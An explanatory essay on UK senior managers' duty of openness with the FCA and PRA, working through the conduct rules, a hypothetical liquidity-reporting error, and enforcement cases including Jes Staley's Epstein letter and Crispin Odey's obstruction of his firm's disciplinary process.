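A person breaks a conduct rule only if they are "personally culpable". According to the FCA's *COCON 3 General factors for assessing compliance*, this means their conduct was deliberate or fell below a standard that would be reasonable in all the circumstances. The FCA does not have to show that someone meant to hide anything, because carelessness is enough.

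The same standard applied to approved persons before 2016, which is how the FCA could fine Macris for negligence. The standard makes Rule 3 and Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 easier to enforce than Rule 1, because a lack of integrity involves intention, recklessness or turning a blind eye. An executive who forgets to mention a large loss may have been careless, but one who decides to hide it has probably also broken Rule 1.

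What is reasonable depends on the job. For senior managers, the FCA considers:

- whether they took reasonable care with the information they had, and reached a reasonable conclusion;
- the size and complexity of the business;
- the role set out in their statement of responsibilities;
- what they knew, or should have known, about the regulator's concerns.

The last of these would have counted heavily against Macris, because he had seen the FSA's list of what it wanted to be told.

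The culpability standard comes from guidance, and the FCA qualifies it with the words "without prejudice to section 66A of the Act". That section of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives the FCA its power to discipline individuals at firms in the regime, and section 66B gives the PRA a matching power. There are three grounds for action:

- The person broke a conduct rule.
- The person was knowingly concerned in a breach by the firm, which is the ground the FSA used against Tidjane Thiam under the older law.
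- The firm broke a requirement in an area for which a senior manager was responsible, and the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

Lawyers call the last of these the duty of responsibility. It comes from the Parliamentary Commission's proposal, but Parliament dropped the reversed burden of proof, so the regulator has to prove that the manager's steps were inadequate. If a bank breaks Principle 11 by keeping quiet, the regulator could use this ground against the manager responsible for the bank's reporting, but it would first have to prove the bank's breach.

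### The law around the rules

#### Making people aware of the rules

Section 64A of the Act lets the FCA make rules about the conduct of individuals. Under section 64B, as the FCA's *COCON 2.3 Firms* explains, the firm must notify its people of the rules that apply to them and take all reasonable steps, including suitable training, to ensure that they understand those rules.

#### Reporting staff who break them

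Under section 64C, a firm must tell the regulator when it disciplines someone for breaking a conduct rule. The FCA's *SUP 15.11 Notification of COCON breaches and disciplinary action* lists what counts as discipline: a formal written warning, suspension, dismissal, a pay cut, or recovery of pay already received. Suspending someone while the firm investigates does not count.

The FCA wants reports about senior managers within seven business days of the end of the disciplinary process. For most other staff, firms send one report a year, covering the 12 months to the end of August. A firm cannot avoid the obligation by promising confidentiality in a settlement with a departing employee. It may also have to report a significant breach immediately, whether or not it has disciplined anyone.

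Section 64C is probably a poor way to find people who have hidden things from regulators, because it depends on the firm disciplining them, and a firm that benefited from an employee's silence has little reason to do that. The regulator is more likely to hear about the silence after new management takes over, or when the firm and the employee fall out.

#### The crime of misleading a regulator

Section 398 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly give the FCA or PRA materially false or misleading information while purporting to comply with a requirement under the Act. The penalty is a fine. Section 177 covers lies told to investigators using their compulsory powers, and carries up to two years in prison.

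The offence in section 398 can apply to companies and individuals. If a company commits an offence under the Act, an officer who consented to it, connived at it or allowed it through neglect can also be criminally liable under section 400.

The FCA warns that failing to disclose relevant information may be an offence under section 398. That seems right when the omission makes an answer or a return misleading. It is harder to see how the offence could cover a manager who never communicates with the regulator, because the offence consists of giving information. So the criminal law mainly deals with false statements, and regulators have to rely on the conduct rules when a manager says nothing.

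#### Who pays the fine

The General Provisions in the FCA's Handbook bar a firm, unless it is a sole trader, from paying a fine that the FCA has imposed on a current or former employee, director or partner. Firms also may not buy or claim on insurance that would cover a regulatory fine, but they may insure against the cost of defending a case.

Without this ban, a chief executive who kept quiet for the company's benefit could expect the company to pay the fine, and the personal duty would lose much of its point. The ban means that individuals must pay their own fines, although they may have to pay little for their defence.

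#### Legal privilege

Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 does not require anyone to hand over legally privileged communications, such as a lawyer's confidential advice. But since April 2026 the FCA has stated expressly that a matter is not exempt from reporting just because it appears in a privileged document.

### An example: an error in a liquidity return

Suppose a bank regularly sends the PRA its liquidity coverage ratio. This compares the bank's cash and easily sold assets with the cash outflows it would expect during 30 days of severe stress. Normally it must be at least 100%. The bank has £55 billion of these assets and reports expected outflows of £50 billion, so its ratio is 110%.

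A junior trader on the desk that manages the bank's funding notices that £8 billion of deposits from investment funds are in the wrong category. In its return, the bank has classed them as money that clients keep there to run their daily operations, and has assumed that 25% of it, or £2 billion, would leave in a crisis. But the funds are keeping spare cash there, and the bank should assume that all £8 billion would leave. Expected outflows rise to £56 billion and the ratio falls to about 98%. The bank has been telling the PRA that it is comfortably above the minimum when it is below it.

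The trader is not certified. The manager who runs the liquidity reporting team is certified but is not responsible for contact with regulators. The chief risk officer's statement of responsibilities covers liquidity risk, while the finance director is responsible for the returns.

| Who | Duties | What they must do | What could be a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | Rules 2 and 3, from the FCA only | Tell the bank promptly through its internal procedures, and answer honestly if a regulator asks | Keeping the error to themselves, or holding back when a regulator asks |
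| Certified manager | Rules 2 and 3, from the FCA and PRA | Check the error and pass it up promptly, with no need to contact the PRA directly | Correcting the next return quietly, or persuading colleagues not to report |
| Chief risk officer | The same rules, plus the four senior manager rules | Make sure that the PRA and FCA hear about the shortfall without being asked, and check that the finance director is reporting the faulty returns | Assuming that a colleague has reported it despite signs that nobody has |
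| The bank | Principle 11, Fundamental Rule 7 and detailed notification rules | Tell the PRA immediately that the ratio is below the minimum and that past returns may be wrong, inform the FCA, and correct the returns | Waiting until it has established the exact figure or cause |

The bank's duty to notify begins when it has information that reasonably suggests a problem, so it cannot wait for certainty. The PRA also requires firms to tell it immediately if they may have given it inaccurate information. In a first call, the bank might say little more than that it has found an error, thinks its ratio is below 100% and is checking the figures.

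Small changes to the facts would alter who is at fault. If the trader reports the error and the manager does nothing, the trader has done what Rules 2 and 3 require. If a PRA supervisor asks the trader about those deposits, the trader must answer, even if the manager is supposed to be dealing with the matter. If the manager sends the PRA a corrected return with a knowingly false explanation, the manager may have committed a crime.

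The chief risk officer has the hardest judgement to make. At first she can assume that the finance director is telling the PRA about the old returns, because they are his responsibility. She can no longer assume this if he mentions a week later that he would rather wait for the year-end accounts. The shortfall was always her concern, because liquidity risk is in her statement of responsibilities.

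### If the bank decides to say nothing

The duties described so far on the bank and on its people do not conflict, and the personal rules mostly determine who has to do what. The rules are tested when the chief risk officer wants to disclose something to the PRA and the rest of the board votes against it.

The senior manager cannot rely on the vote, because Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 binds her personally. The FCA expects her to make sure that the regulator gets information within her responsibilities, and in its Consumer Duty example it says that senior managers can make the report themselves. The FCA also says that if an overseas firm's head office presses ahead with a plan that a senior manager at its UK branch thinks is likely to break UK rules, the manager should promptly inform the regulator.

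The FCA does not say what a senior manager at a UK bank should do if she is outvoted, and her lawyers might argue over the words "otherwise appropriate". But it is hard to see how silence could be appropriate when the bank is below its minimum liquidity and the PRA believes it is not, so she would probably have to call the PRA herself. The bank could not pay any fine she received for staying silent, and any colleague who punished her for calling would risk breaking the integrity rule.

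## The Staley case, 2019 to 2025

In October 2019 Barclays wrote to the FCA about its chief executive Jes Staley's association with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. Two statements in the letter were wrong. Staley did not write or send the letter, but he approved it, and only he knew the full facts. The FCA decided in 2023 to fine him and ban him from senior roles in finance. The Upper Tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 and reduced the fine.

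The FCA's case against Staley was only about what he had allowed Barclays to tell the regulator. The FCA did not allege that he took part in Epstein's crimes or knew about them.

### The FCA's question

US authorities arrested Epstein on sex-trafficking charges in July 2019, and he died in prison in August. Newspapers wrote about prominent people who had known him, including Staley. The two had met in 1999 or 2000, when Staley was running JPMorgan's private bank and Epstein was a client there. On 9 August the FCA's head of enforcement sent two of the articles to Jonathan Davidson, the director responsible for supervising Barclays. Davidson discussed them with Andrew Bailey, then the FCA's chief executive, and they decided to start by phoning Barclays' chair, Nigel Higgins.

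The Upper Tribunal's judgment, *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), examines that call closely because Davidson and Higgins remembered it differently. The call took place on 15 August and lasted less than seven minutes. Davidson said he had asked what Barclays had done to understand the relationship and whether there was anything improper about it. Higgins understood the question to be whether Staley could or should have known about Epstein's crimes against girls.

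The FCA's short note of the call records a request for Barclays to explain in writing how it had satisfied itself that there was "no impropriety to the relationship", but no question about how close the two men were. Davidson never put his request to Barclays in writing.

The Tribunal found it "extraordinary" that the FCA could regard a letter from a bank as an adequate substitute for a proper note of its own. Where Davidson and Higgins disagreed about their conversations, the Tribunal preferred Higgins's evidence.

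### How Barclays wrote its answer

Higgins passed the request to Robert Hoyt, the bank's general counsel. The original plan was for Staley to write his own account, which Barclays would send on. After discussions that included Staley's personal lawyer, they decided the bank should reply instead.

Hoyt based his draft on talking points that Staley had used in September 2019 at Bowdoin, an American college where he was a trustee. The trustees also wanted to know about Epstein. Several people at Barclays had helped write the talking points, but Hoyt said that Staley was the main source. Hoyt understood them to contain all the relevant facts.

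Higgins read Davidson a draft of the letter over the phone. Davidson could not tell the Tribunal much about whether he had then asked for the wording that there was no close relationship.

The final letter, from Higgins and dated 8 October, said Staley had confirmed that he "did not have a close relationship with Mr. Epstein", and that his last contact with Epstein was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015". According to the FCA, Barclays showed Staley a near-final draft and expressly asked him to confirm that the language was fair and accurate. He replied that he was comfortable with it.

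Bailey said that the FCA relied on the letter and decided to take no further action at that time. In November, JPMorgan told the FCA that investigations by US authorities had led it to find documents about the two men. The FCA used its legal powers to get the emails and opened an investigation into Staley in December.

The FCA learned the truth from emails supplied by Staley's former employer, not through the personal duty to be open. Without those emails, the letter would probably have ended the matter.

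In October 2021 the FCA sent Staley its preliminary conclusions, and he resigned within days. Settlement talks failed, and the FCA issued its decision notice in May 2023. He took the case to the Tribunal, which heard it in March and April 2025 and gave judgment on 26 June.

### Staley's defence

Staley argued that the Tribunal should read the letter in context. He said Barclays wrote it only to assure the FCA that neither he nor the bank had known about or been involved in Epstein's crimes, not to define his relationship with Epstein. He argued that it was therefore wrong to judge his state of mind when he approved the letter by comparing two of its sentences with a large collection of old emails.

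The evidence gave this argument some support. The FCA had asked its question informally, and the bank's chair had understood it much as Staley said he had. The bank's most senior lawyer had drafted the reply.

Barclays also already knew some embarrassing facts. The talking points disclosed that Staley had visited Epstein while Epstein was serving his sentence, and had been to his private island twice, most recently in April 2015. They also said the two men had become "professionally fairly close". If Barclays knew all this and still wrote that the relationship was not close, Staley could reasonably say that the wording was the bank's own choice.

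Staley also defended the two statements, saying that he had only two or three personal friends and that Epstein was not one of them. He said that the relationship was close only professionally, and that his emails sounded intimate because he wrote that way to everyone. Higgins supported him, saying that Staley wrote "extraordinarily affectionate emails to lots of people". Staley said that by "contact" he had meant meeting in person, and he and Epstein had last definitely met in April 2015, nearly eight months before he joined Barclays.

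His lawyers also argued that someone with his record was unlikely to have taken such a risk. He had worked in banking for four decades without anyone finding that he lacked integrity. If the Tribunal had accepted all this, it would have seen the letter as a misunderstanding and Staley as careless at worst.

### Were the statements inaccurate?

The Tribunal considered this first and treated it as an objective question. Staley's beliefs were relevant only to whether he knew the statements were wrong.

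Staley and Epstein exchanged over 1,200 emails between 2008 and 2012. In July 2008, soon after Epstein went to prison, Staley asked him how much pay to request from JPMorgan. He wrote from Epstein's ranch in 2009, "I deeply appreciate our friendship. I have few so profound." In 2012 he called Epstein "my most cherished friend". In January 2015 he compared the two of them to the core of a Greek army, standing shoulder to shoulder whatever the threat. Later that year he kept Epstein informed while Barclays was recruiting him. Epstein advised him in July to stick to the phone, but in October Staley was still emailing him about the coming board vote on his appointment.

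The Tribunal thought these confidences mattered more than the affectionate language. Staley had repeatedly trusted Epstein with sensitive, non-public information about his employer's deals and his own career, which the Tribunal called "the most obvious manifestation of a close relationship". It also compared the emails with warm messages Staley had sent to other people, and found none that matched them.

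The Tribunal rejected as "fallacious" Staley's distinction between professional and personal closeness. The letter had denied a close relationship of any kind, and a relationship that begins in business can become personally close. Staley's lawyers said the Tribunal could not judge how close the two men were without knowing how Epstein dealt with other influential people in his network. The Tribunal replied that those relationships were irrelevant because the evidence about this one was "overwhelming". Under cross-examination, Staley admitted that he "misspoke" when he said the relationship was not close.

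The statement about their last contact was easier to disprove because it depended on dates. The last direct email in evidence was from 25 October 2015, and Staley said they last spoke by phone on or around 29 October. He started at Barclays on 1 December. The Tribunal accepted that April could count as "well before" he joined, but not late October. It held that "contact" ordinarily includes emails and phone calls, and Staley eventually agreed.

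The two men had also communicated through Staley's daughter in 2016 and 2017, which the Tribunal counted as contact. Epstein once asked her whether her father would like to be considered "for treasury", and she replied that he had said not yet.

### What he knew, and whether he saw the risk

An inaccurate letter could be an honest mistake, so the integrity charge depended on whether Staley had been reckless. The FCA had recently lost a case on this very question. As Clifford Chance's *The Upper Tribunal criticises the FCA's approach to enforcement* (2023) explains, it failed to persuade the Tribunal of its view of recklessness in a case against three former employees of the bank Julius Baer. The Tribunal applied the test from that case to Staley, which meant asking:

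1. What facts did he know, and in particular did he know that the letter was inaccurate when he approved it?
2. Knowing those facts, was he aware that approving the letter risked misleading the FCA?
3. Was it unreasonable to take that risk?

Under this test, someone who fails to notice a risk is not reckless, even if a more competent person would have noticed it. The Tribunal can infer that a person saw a risk because it would have been obvious to anyone in their position, but it must still decide whether that person did see it. Staley's lawyers conceded on the third question that taking the risk was unreasonable if he had been aware of it, so the dispute was about what he knew and whether he saw the risk.

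#### What he had told Barclays

To decide what Staley knew, the Tribunal looked at how he had described Epstein to colleagues over four years. In October 2015 the Mail on Sunday contacted Epstein about Staley's likely appointment. Staley emailed Epstein that he would keep things simple and say he had known Epstein as a client. A week later lawyers for Barclays told the newspaper that Staley was "at best an acquaintance" of Epstein. Staley's suggested changes to the wording reached the bank too late, and he never pointed out that "acquaintance" was inaccurate.

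The Tribunal found that the bank's picture of the relationship remained wrong until the letter went out.

| When | What Staley led Barclays to believe | What the Tribunal found |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | He had become acquainted with Epstein through JPMorgan's private bank, and they were not close | He was still confiding in Epstein about the Barclays job |
| July 2019 | Contact became infrequent after Epstein's conviction in 2008, and then stopped | They were in frequent contact until October 2015 |
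| September 2019 | After 2008 they had some meetings, and about one dinner a year | He had visited Epstein's house about 40 times between July 2009 and the end of 2012 |
| September 2019 | He had stopped at Epstein's island in April 2015 because he was passing | He had travelled to the Caribbean on Epstein's plane |
| September 2019 | He had had no contact with Epstein since December 2015 | They had communicated through his daughter in 2016 and 2017 |

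This defeated the argument that Barclays knew the facts and chose its own words. The Tribunal concluded that the bank did not have a full and accurate picture, and that Staley was responsible for the gaps. It accepted that in 2015 he no longer had access to his JPMorgan emails and might have been vague about details. But he must have known that the relationship was close, because he was still discussing his new job with Epstein that October.

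The Tribunal also found that Staley had a clear motive for playing down the relationship, according to the FCA's announcement of the result (2025). When he described it to Barclays, he had no reason to think the emails would come out. Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) reports that the Tribunal therefore concluded that he knew the letter was inaccurate. Two of the chambers' barristers represented the FCA.

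#### The risk of misleading the FCA

Staley's narrow reading of the FCA's question did not help his case, because even if the FCA only wanted to know whether he should have been aware of Epstein's crimes, Barclays could not answer without knowing how well he knew Epstein. The Tribunal found that Higgins and Hoyt both understood that the reply had to cover the relationship itself. Three days before the letter went out, Higgins told Hoyt by email that the FCA was "probably more worried about judgement than involvement in wrong-doing".

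Staley also said he had wanted Barclays to be involved in preparing the Bowdoin talking points because the bank would need the same information to answer the FCA. The talking points were largely a history of his relationship with Epstein, so this statement is hard to reconcile with his claim that the letter had nothing to do with the nature of that relationship.

The Tribunal said that the FCA must be able to rely on people to tell it the truth in full, and that Staley, as chief executive of a major bank, had a particularly important responsibility. According to Lewis Silkin's *Upper Tribunal upholds ban from financial services industry senior management roles* (2025), the Tribunal would also have expected him to be especially careful because the FCA had investigated him before.

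The Tribunal agreed with the FCA that Staley had been reckless, which under its own test meant he had seen the risk. The Tribunal partly inferred this, since nobody produced a message in which he admitted it. But he was being asked about his own friendship and phone calls, and he needed no expert advice to answer.

The Tribunal found that some of Staley's evidence lacked credibility, though it did not think he had deliberately tried to mislead it. He often remembered helpful events clearly and forgot awkward ones. The Tribunal also found that he had told the FCA something untrue in an interview, when he said he'd had no idea about the conduct that led to Epstein's arrest.

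### What each rule added

The FCA had charged Staley with breaking Rule 1 (integrity), Rule 3 (being open and cooperative) and Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 (disclosure). His lawyers argued that if he had not lacked integrity, he had not broken the other two rules either. The Tribunal disagreed, saying it could find a breach of either of those rules on the basis of "a lesser degree of culpability", such as failing to take reasonable care over the letter.

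This meant the FCA could still have punished Staley for approving the letter carelessly if the integrity charge had failed because the Tribunal believed he never noticed the risk. It also supports the FCA's guidance that negligence is enough to break the openness rules, which matters because the guidance does not bind the Tribunal.

The Tribunal found that Staley had broken all three rules. The integrity finding depended on his state of mind. Rule 3 concerned the false answer the FCA received to its question, and it did not matter that someone else had written it. The Upper Tribunal's official headnote describes the allegation as "failing to correct inaccurate statements in a letter sent by his employer". In 2012, Achilles Macris had similarly failed to correct misleading statements made to the FSA on a conference call.

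Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 applies even when a regulator has not asked a question, so it could in principle have required Staley to tell the FCA about Epstein before Davidson phoned. The FCA did not bring that case. It relied on the letter, which answered a question, so the judgment doesn't settle when a chief executive must volunteer embarrassing information about himself.

The openness rules probably made little difference to Staley's punishment, because the same act broke all three rules and the FCA based its argument that he was unfit for senior roles on his lack of integrity. The openness rules would have mattered far more if he had only been careless.

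### The fine, the forfeited shares and the ban

The FCA had decided to fine Staley £1,812,800. As with Macris, it calculated the fine starting from a percentage of his income over 12 months. Banks pay chief executives partly in deferred shares, which they award in one year and hand over later. After the FCA published its decision in October 2023, Barclays decided not to give Staley deferred shares he could have been entitled to.

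The Tribunal recalculated the fine without counting those shares as income and arrived at £1,107,306.92, about 39% less than the FCA's figure. Staley got no settlement discount because he had contested the case.

Staley had to forgo a total of £17.8 million after leaving Barclays, according to LexisNexis (2025), which is about 16 times the fine. The bank made its decision on his deferred shares only after the FCA had published its findings, so the regulator's case had financial consequences well beyond the fine.

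The ban, set out in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), covers senior management roles and other positions of significant influence at regulated financial firms. It does not stop Staley from taking a more junior job in the industry. The Tribunal could set the fine itself, but on the ban it could only dismiss Staley's challenge or tell the FCA to reconsider. It dismissed the challenge.

Both regulators wanted other executives to notice the case. When the FCA announced its decision in 2023, the PRA publicly supported it and said it was "imperative" for senior managers to be open and cooperative (The Irish Times, *Ex-Barclays chief Jes Staley banned for misleading watchdog over Epstein*, 2023). The FCA had never before sought to ban a current or former chief executive of one of the UK's "Big Four" banks, according to *Staley v FCA* by 4 Stone Buildings, another barristers' chambers that acted for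 the FCA.

The ban may have mattered less to Staley than it would have to a younger executive, because he was 68 when the Tribunal ruled and had left Barclays more than three years earlier. But it fits the older cases, in which the regulators banned the Keydata executives who had lied but not Macris or Tidjane Thiam, whom they did not accuse of breaking the rules deliberately or recklessly.

This was Staley's second personal penalty. In May 2018 the FCA and the PRA had fined him £642,430 for how he responded to a whistleblower's letter. He had broken Barclays' whistleblowing policy, and the FCA found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, a breach of Rule 2. He kept his job, and seventeen months later he approved the letter about Epstein. The earlier fine did not make him careful, though one case cannot show whether fines deter executives in general.

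Staley did not seek permission to appeal against the Tribunal's ruling by the deadline of 10 July 2025. The FCA issued its final notice on 23 July, five years and nine months after the letter.

### Barclays' part in the letter

Barclays sent the letter and had its own duty under Principle 11 to be open with the FCA. Yet the investigation the FCA opened in December 2019 was into Staley, and its announcement of the final outcome mentions no penalty for the bank. The FCA does not explain this there, but the Tribunal's findings suggest a reason. The FCA would have had to show that Barclays was at fault, and Higgins and Hoyt, whom the Tribunal considered straightforward witnesses, had relied on what their chief executive told them.

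Some people at Barclays knew things that the letter left out. In October 2015 Staley told Stephen Doherty, the head of corporate relations, that he had been in contact with Epstein until fairly recently, and Doherty advised him to stop. Sasha Wiggins, Staley's chief of staff, took notes when he answered the Bowdoin trustees' questions. Her notes suggest that he described Epstein as a client who had become a personal friend, which she had never heard him say before. She did not pass the notes to anyone else at the bank. The Tribunal did not criticise Doherty or Wiggins for this, and it accepted Doherty's evidence in full.

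The FCA might have tried to combine these fragments into a case that Barclays should have known the letter was misleading. It might also have argued that a chief executive's knowledge counts as the bank's. Either way, shareholders would have paid for a letter that misled the bank's own chair as well as the regulator. The case against Staley was simpler because he had all the facts. Financial Reporter's *FCA fines and bans ex-Barclays CEO over Epstein links* notes that in 2023 the FCA said there was "no excuse" for his failure to correct the letter, because nobody else at Barclays knew the full extent of his relationship with Epstein or exactly when the two had been in contact.

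## Other cases against individuals since 2016, and how rare they are

The FCA charged Staley under the openness rules as well as the integrity rule, which is unusual. In most of the other cases described here, the regulators alleged only a lack of integrity and used the person's allegedly misleading statements to them as part of the evidence. A count of only Individual Conduct Rule 3 breaches would miss those cases.

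The table is a selection. It leaves out Staley; Akira Kamiya of the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, against whom the PRA acted in 2017; and Jon Frensham, a financial adviser whose case the Tribunal decided in 2021.

| Person | Role | What they misstated or withheld | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edmund Rowland | Head of Banque Havilland's UK branch | Lied to the FCA and in court | Rule 1, over a trading plan | Ban and £352,000 fine |
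| Vladimir Bolelyy | Junior colleague of Rowland | Lied at Rowland's persuasion | Rule 1, over the same plan | Ban and £14,200 fine |
| Mr Markou | Chief executive and owner of a mortgage broker | Gave evidence without checking whether it was accurate | Statement of Principle 1 (integrity), over how he ran the firm | Tribunal cleared him; Court of Appeal largely reversed its decision |
| Stuart Forsyth | Chief executive of a small insurer | Allegedly misled the PRA and an internal investigation about his wife's pay | Integrity rules, old and new | Tribunal found no lack of integrity; regulators dropped the case |
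| Crispin Odey | Founder and majority owner of an investment firm | Falsely claimed that the FCA had agreed to delay his disciplinary hearing, and threatened its staff | Rule 1 | Ban and £1,529,374 fine |

### Lies and careless answers

In September 2017 three employees of Banque Havilland, including Rowland, devised a plan to damage Qatar's currency through manipulative trading. Rowland wanted to impress Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund that might bring the bank business. The plan leaked to the press the following month, and the bank reported itself to the FCA. According to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal finds that Banque Havilland devised a plan* (2026), the Tribunal held that Rowland had lied to the FCA and the court, and had persuaded Bolelyy to lie.

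The lies don't seem to have increased anyone's fine. According to *Gulf in Approach* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya's account of the ruling, the FCA's committee had set the fines in January 2023. The Tribunal did not change the employees' fines but cut the bank's from £10 million to £4 million, mainly because the bank had cooperated since reporting itself.

At Banque Havilland, the firm cooperated and its former employees lied, presumably to protect themselves. The usual worry about a duty on the company is the reverse, that the firm will keep quiet when someone inside might have spoken up. By the time of the appeal, the bank was trying to distance itself from what the former employees had done. A personal duty covers lies like theirs, which a duty on the bank would not easily reach. But the FCA did not need the openness rules to punish these men, because the plan itself broke the integrity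 rule.

Markou's answers were reckless. He was the sole director and shareholder of Financial Solutions (Euro) Limited, which for a time in 2017 had no professional indemnity insurance, the cover that pays customers' claims for bad advice. In 2023 the Tribunal accepted that he did not know this until 10 July 2017, but the Court of Appeal found that he had known since 12 May and had told his advisers to keep processing applications.

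The court also treated the way he gave evidence during the case as a sign that he lacked integrity. A&O Shearman's *Court of Appeal overturns Upper Tribunal decision* (2025) explains that he had relied on his memory and a wish to vindicate himself, and had taken none of the available steps to check what he was saying. A chief executive who answers an important question from memory, with the firm's records within reach, can therefore be in serious trouble without deliberately lying.

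The FCA nearly lost that case. The Tribunal had heard Markou give evidence over several days and believed him. Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact, but here the firm's own documents contradicted the Tribunal's finding.

Dishonesty with a regulator can also hurt a firm's chances of recovering its costs. Solicitors Journal's *Tribunal refuses £1.1m costs claim against FCA in BriceAmery Capital case* reports that a judge rejected the firm's claim for several reasons. She added that she would have refused it anyway, because the firm's director had repeatedly and untruthfully told the FCA that it had never received a complainant's identification documents. She cited the Staley judgment on candour.

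### The case the regulators lost

Stuart Forsyth ran the Scottish Boatowners Mutual Insurance Association. After a whistleblower at the firm made allegations, the regulators accused him of diverting part of his salary and bonus to his wife to save tax, and of then misleading the PRA and an internal investigation about it. The PRA's *Decision Notice* (2019) imposed a ban and a fine of £76,180, and the FCA decided on a ban and a fine of £78,318.

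The Tribunal ruled for Forsyth in July 2021. Gangcuangco's *Upper Tribunal rules against PRA and FCA in Stuart Forsyth case* quotes its conclusion that the facts "cannot support any finding of a lack of integrity". The Tribunal also severely criticised both regulators' conduct, according to Clifford Chance's *Stuart Forsyth v Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority* (2021). The regulators had been late in telling Forsyth about some of the material they held. In *Decision in Stuart Malcolm Forsyth v (1) The Financial Conduct Authority* (2021), the PRA accepted that its approach to finding that material had been flawed and said it had apologised to him and to the court. Both regulators later dropped their fines and bans, as Financial Planning Today's *FCA and PRA drop fines and ban on ex-CEO* reports for the FCA.

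The summary in the Upper Tribunal's *Stuart Malcolm Forsyth v (1) The Financial Conduct Authority* (2021) lists only integrity rules, so the regulators' whole case failed when the Tribunal rejected the integrity charge. Four years later, in Staley's case, the Tribunal said that a person could break the openness rules with less fault than the integrity rules require. Charging Forsyth under the openness rules might have given the regulators a fallback, but they would still have had to prove that he gave the PRA wrong information. The penalty would probably have been lighter too, because a ban is harder to justify against someone who was only careless.

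### Odey and the disciplinary hearing

Odey's misconduct was mostly obstruction. Odey Asset Management's executive committee gave him a final written warning in February 2021 over his behaviour towards female staff. That autumn, after an agency complained about his treatment of a temporary worker, the committee called him to a second disciplinary hearing. On 24 December he used his majority shareholding to remove the whole committee and make himself its only member. He then postponed the hearing indefinitely, saying he could not conduct it impartially. He appointed a new committee in January 2022 and removed it in March.

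The FCA's *Decision Notice* (2025) to Odey describes two phone calls he had with its staff. On 10 January he asked the FCA to assure candidates for the committee that they would not have to consider his case until the FCA's own investigation had reached an outcome. He said that if it refused, he would publish a letter attacking it that day. The head of department on the call refused. On 11 February he told a more junior official that the FCA had verbally agreed to the delay, accused it of breaking the agreement, and said he would go to the press.

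The FCA could show this was false because the head of department had written a detailed note of the January call. In Staley's case the Tribunal had criticised the FCA for keeping a very short note of the call in which it asked Barclays about Epstein.

Odey also misled his firm's members by telling them that pressure from the FCA had forced him to remove the committee. The FCA said it had put no pressure on the firm over the outcome. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining The Upper Tribunal's Decision In Odey v FCA* (2026) adds that he approved minutes that wrongly recorded a compliance officer as having attended a meeting.

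Odey's job as a fund manager required certification, so Rule 3 obliged him to be open and cooperative with the FCA, even though his firm could not complete his certification while he was blocking the hearing. The FCA charged him only under Rule 1, treating the two removals of the committee as the main breaches and his threats and false statements to its staff as further evidence that he lacked integrity. On 14 September 2026 the Tribunal upheld all five of the FCA's allegations, including that he lacked candour in his dealings with the regulator, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Crispin Odey ban*. The ban covers every regulated role and is wider than Staley's.

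The FCA had calculated its fine of £1,835,200 by taking 30% of his income for a year, increasing that by 20% because he removed the second committee after hearing its concerns about the first removal, and doubling the result to deter others. The Tribunal took out the 20% increase. It thought the FCA might be counting the same behaviour twice, and it gave Odey credit for telling the regulator about the removals and appointing new committees fairly quickly. That left £1,529,374, about 60% of his income for the year.

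Though the judgment found he lacked candour, it also gave him credit for cooperating. He had little prospect of hiding the removals, because a firm of that type must have at least two people directing it and the firm itself told the FCA that it was breaking this rule. His false statements were about his reasons and about what the FCA had agreed to, which were easier to misrepresent.

Odey's disciplinary hearing finally took place in November 2022, before a committee whose members he had appointed. The committee found two technical breaches of the warning and ordered more training and a one-year management embargo. The FCA closed its investigation into the firm in December 2023 and pursued only Odey.

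### Silence without a false statement

Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 is the rule aimed at managers who say nothing, but Staley's case was about a misleading letter, so it did not test how the rule applies to silence.

The FCA appears to have enforced the rule at least once against someone whose only breach was failing to disclose information. In 2024 it fined Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of the payments company Wise, for not telling the regulator about a tax penalty he had received.

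That was probably an unusually simple case to prove. A tax penalty has a date and an amount, and the person who receives it can hardly claim that a colleague was responsible for reporting it. The penalty also concerned the manager personally, so a duty on the company might not have covered it.

A case over unreported bad news about the firm's business is much harder to prove. Suppose a bank's head of lending suspects that customers are about to default in large numbers, and nobody tells the regulator. The FCA would have to establish when the suspicion became definite enough to report and whether the manager could reasonably assume that the finance director was dealing with it.

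None of the cases in the table is of this kind. The closest is still the censure of Tidjane Thiam over Prudential's bid for AIA. That censure came before the Senior Managers Regime and relied on the company's breach.

Odey was briefly in a senior manager's role, standing in on his own committee under a rule that allows temporary cover for up to 12 weeks. The FCA did not make clear until April 2026 that Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 bound people in that position.

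### Punishing a person for the firm's breach

Regulators can also punish someone for being knowingly concerned in a breach by the firm, as they did with two Metro Bank executives in a case about misleading investors.

Banks must hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, which count riskier loans more heavily. Metro Bank had counted some commercial property loans at 50% of their value instead of 100%. In October 2018 it announced risk-weighted assets of £7,398 million, although its chief executive, Craig Donaldson, and its finance chief, David Arden, knew about the error. In January 2019 it corrected the figure to about £8.9 billion, and its shares fell 39% in a day.

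The FCA fined the bank £10,002,300 for publishing misleading information. Donaldson and Arden took their cases to the Tribunal, which agreed that they had been knowingly concerned in the breach. The Tribunal reduced their fines by a quarter for cooperating fully with the FCA and PRA, to £167,325 and £100,950, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal upholds decisions against Metro Bank's former CEO and CFO* (2025).

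They argued that the bank's duty of confidentiality to the PRA had prevented it from telling the market, but the Tribunal did not find it credible that they had believed this. They also relied on advice from the bank's solicitors, but the solicitors had not received key information and had advised on a different question. The board and the audit committee had also received incomplete or wrong information.

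The confidentiality defence suggests that the PRA already knew something about the problem. If so, a duty to be open with regulators would have made little difference, because investors were the ones who lacked the information.

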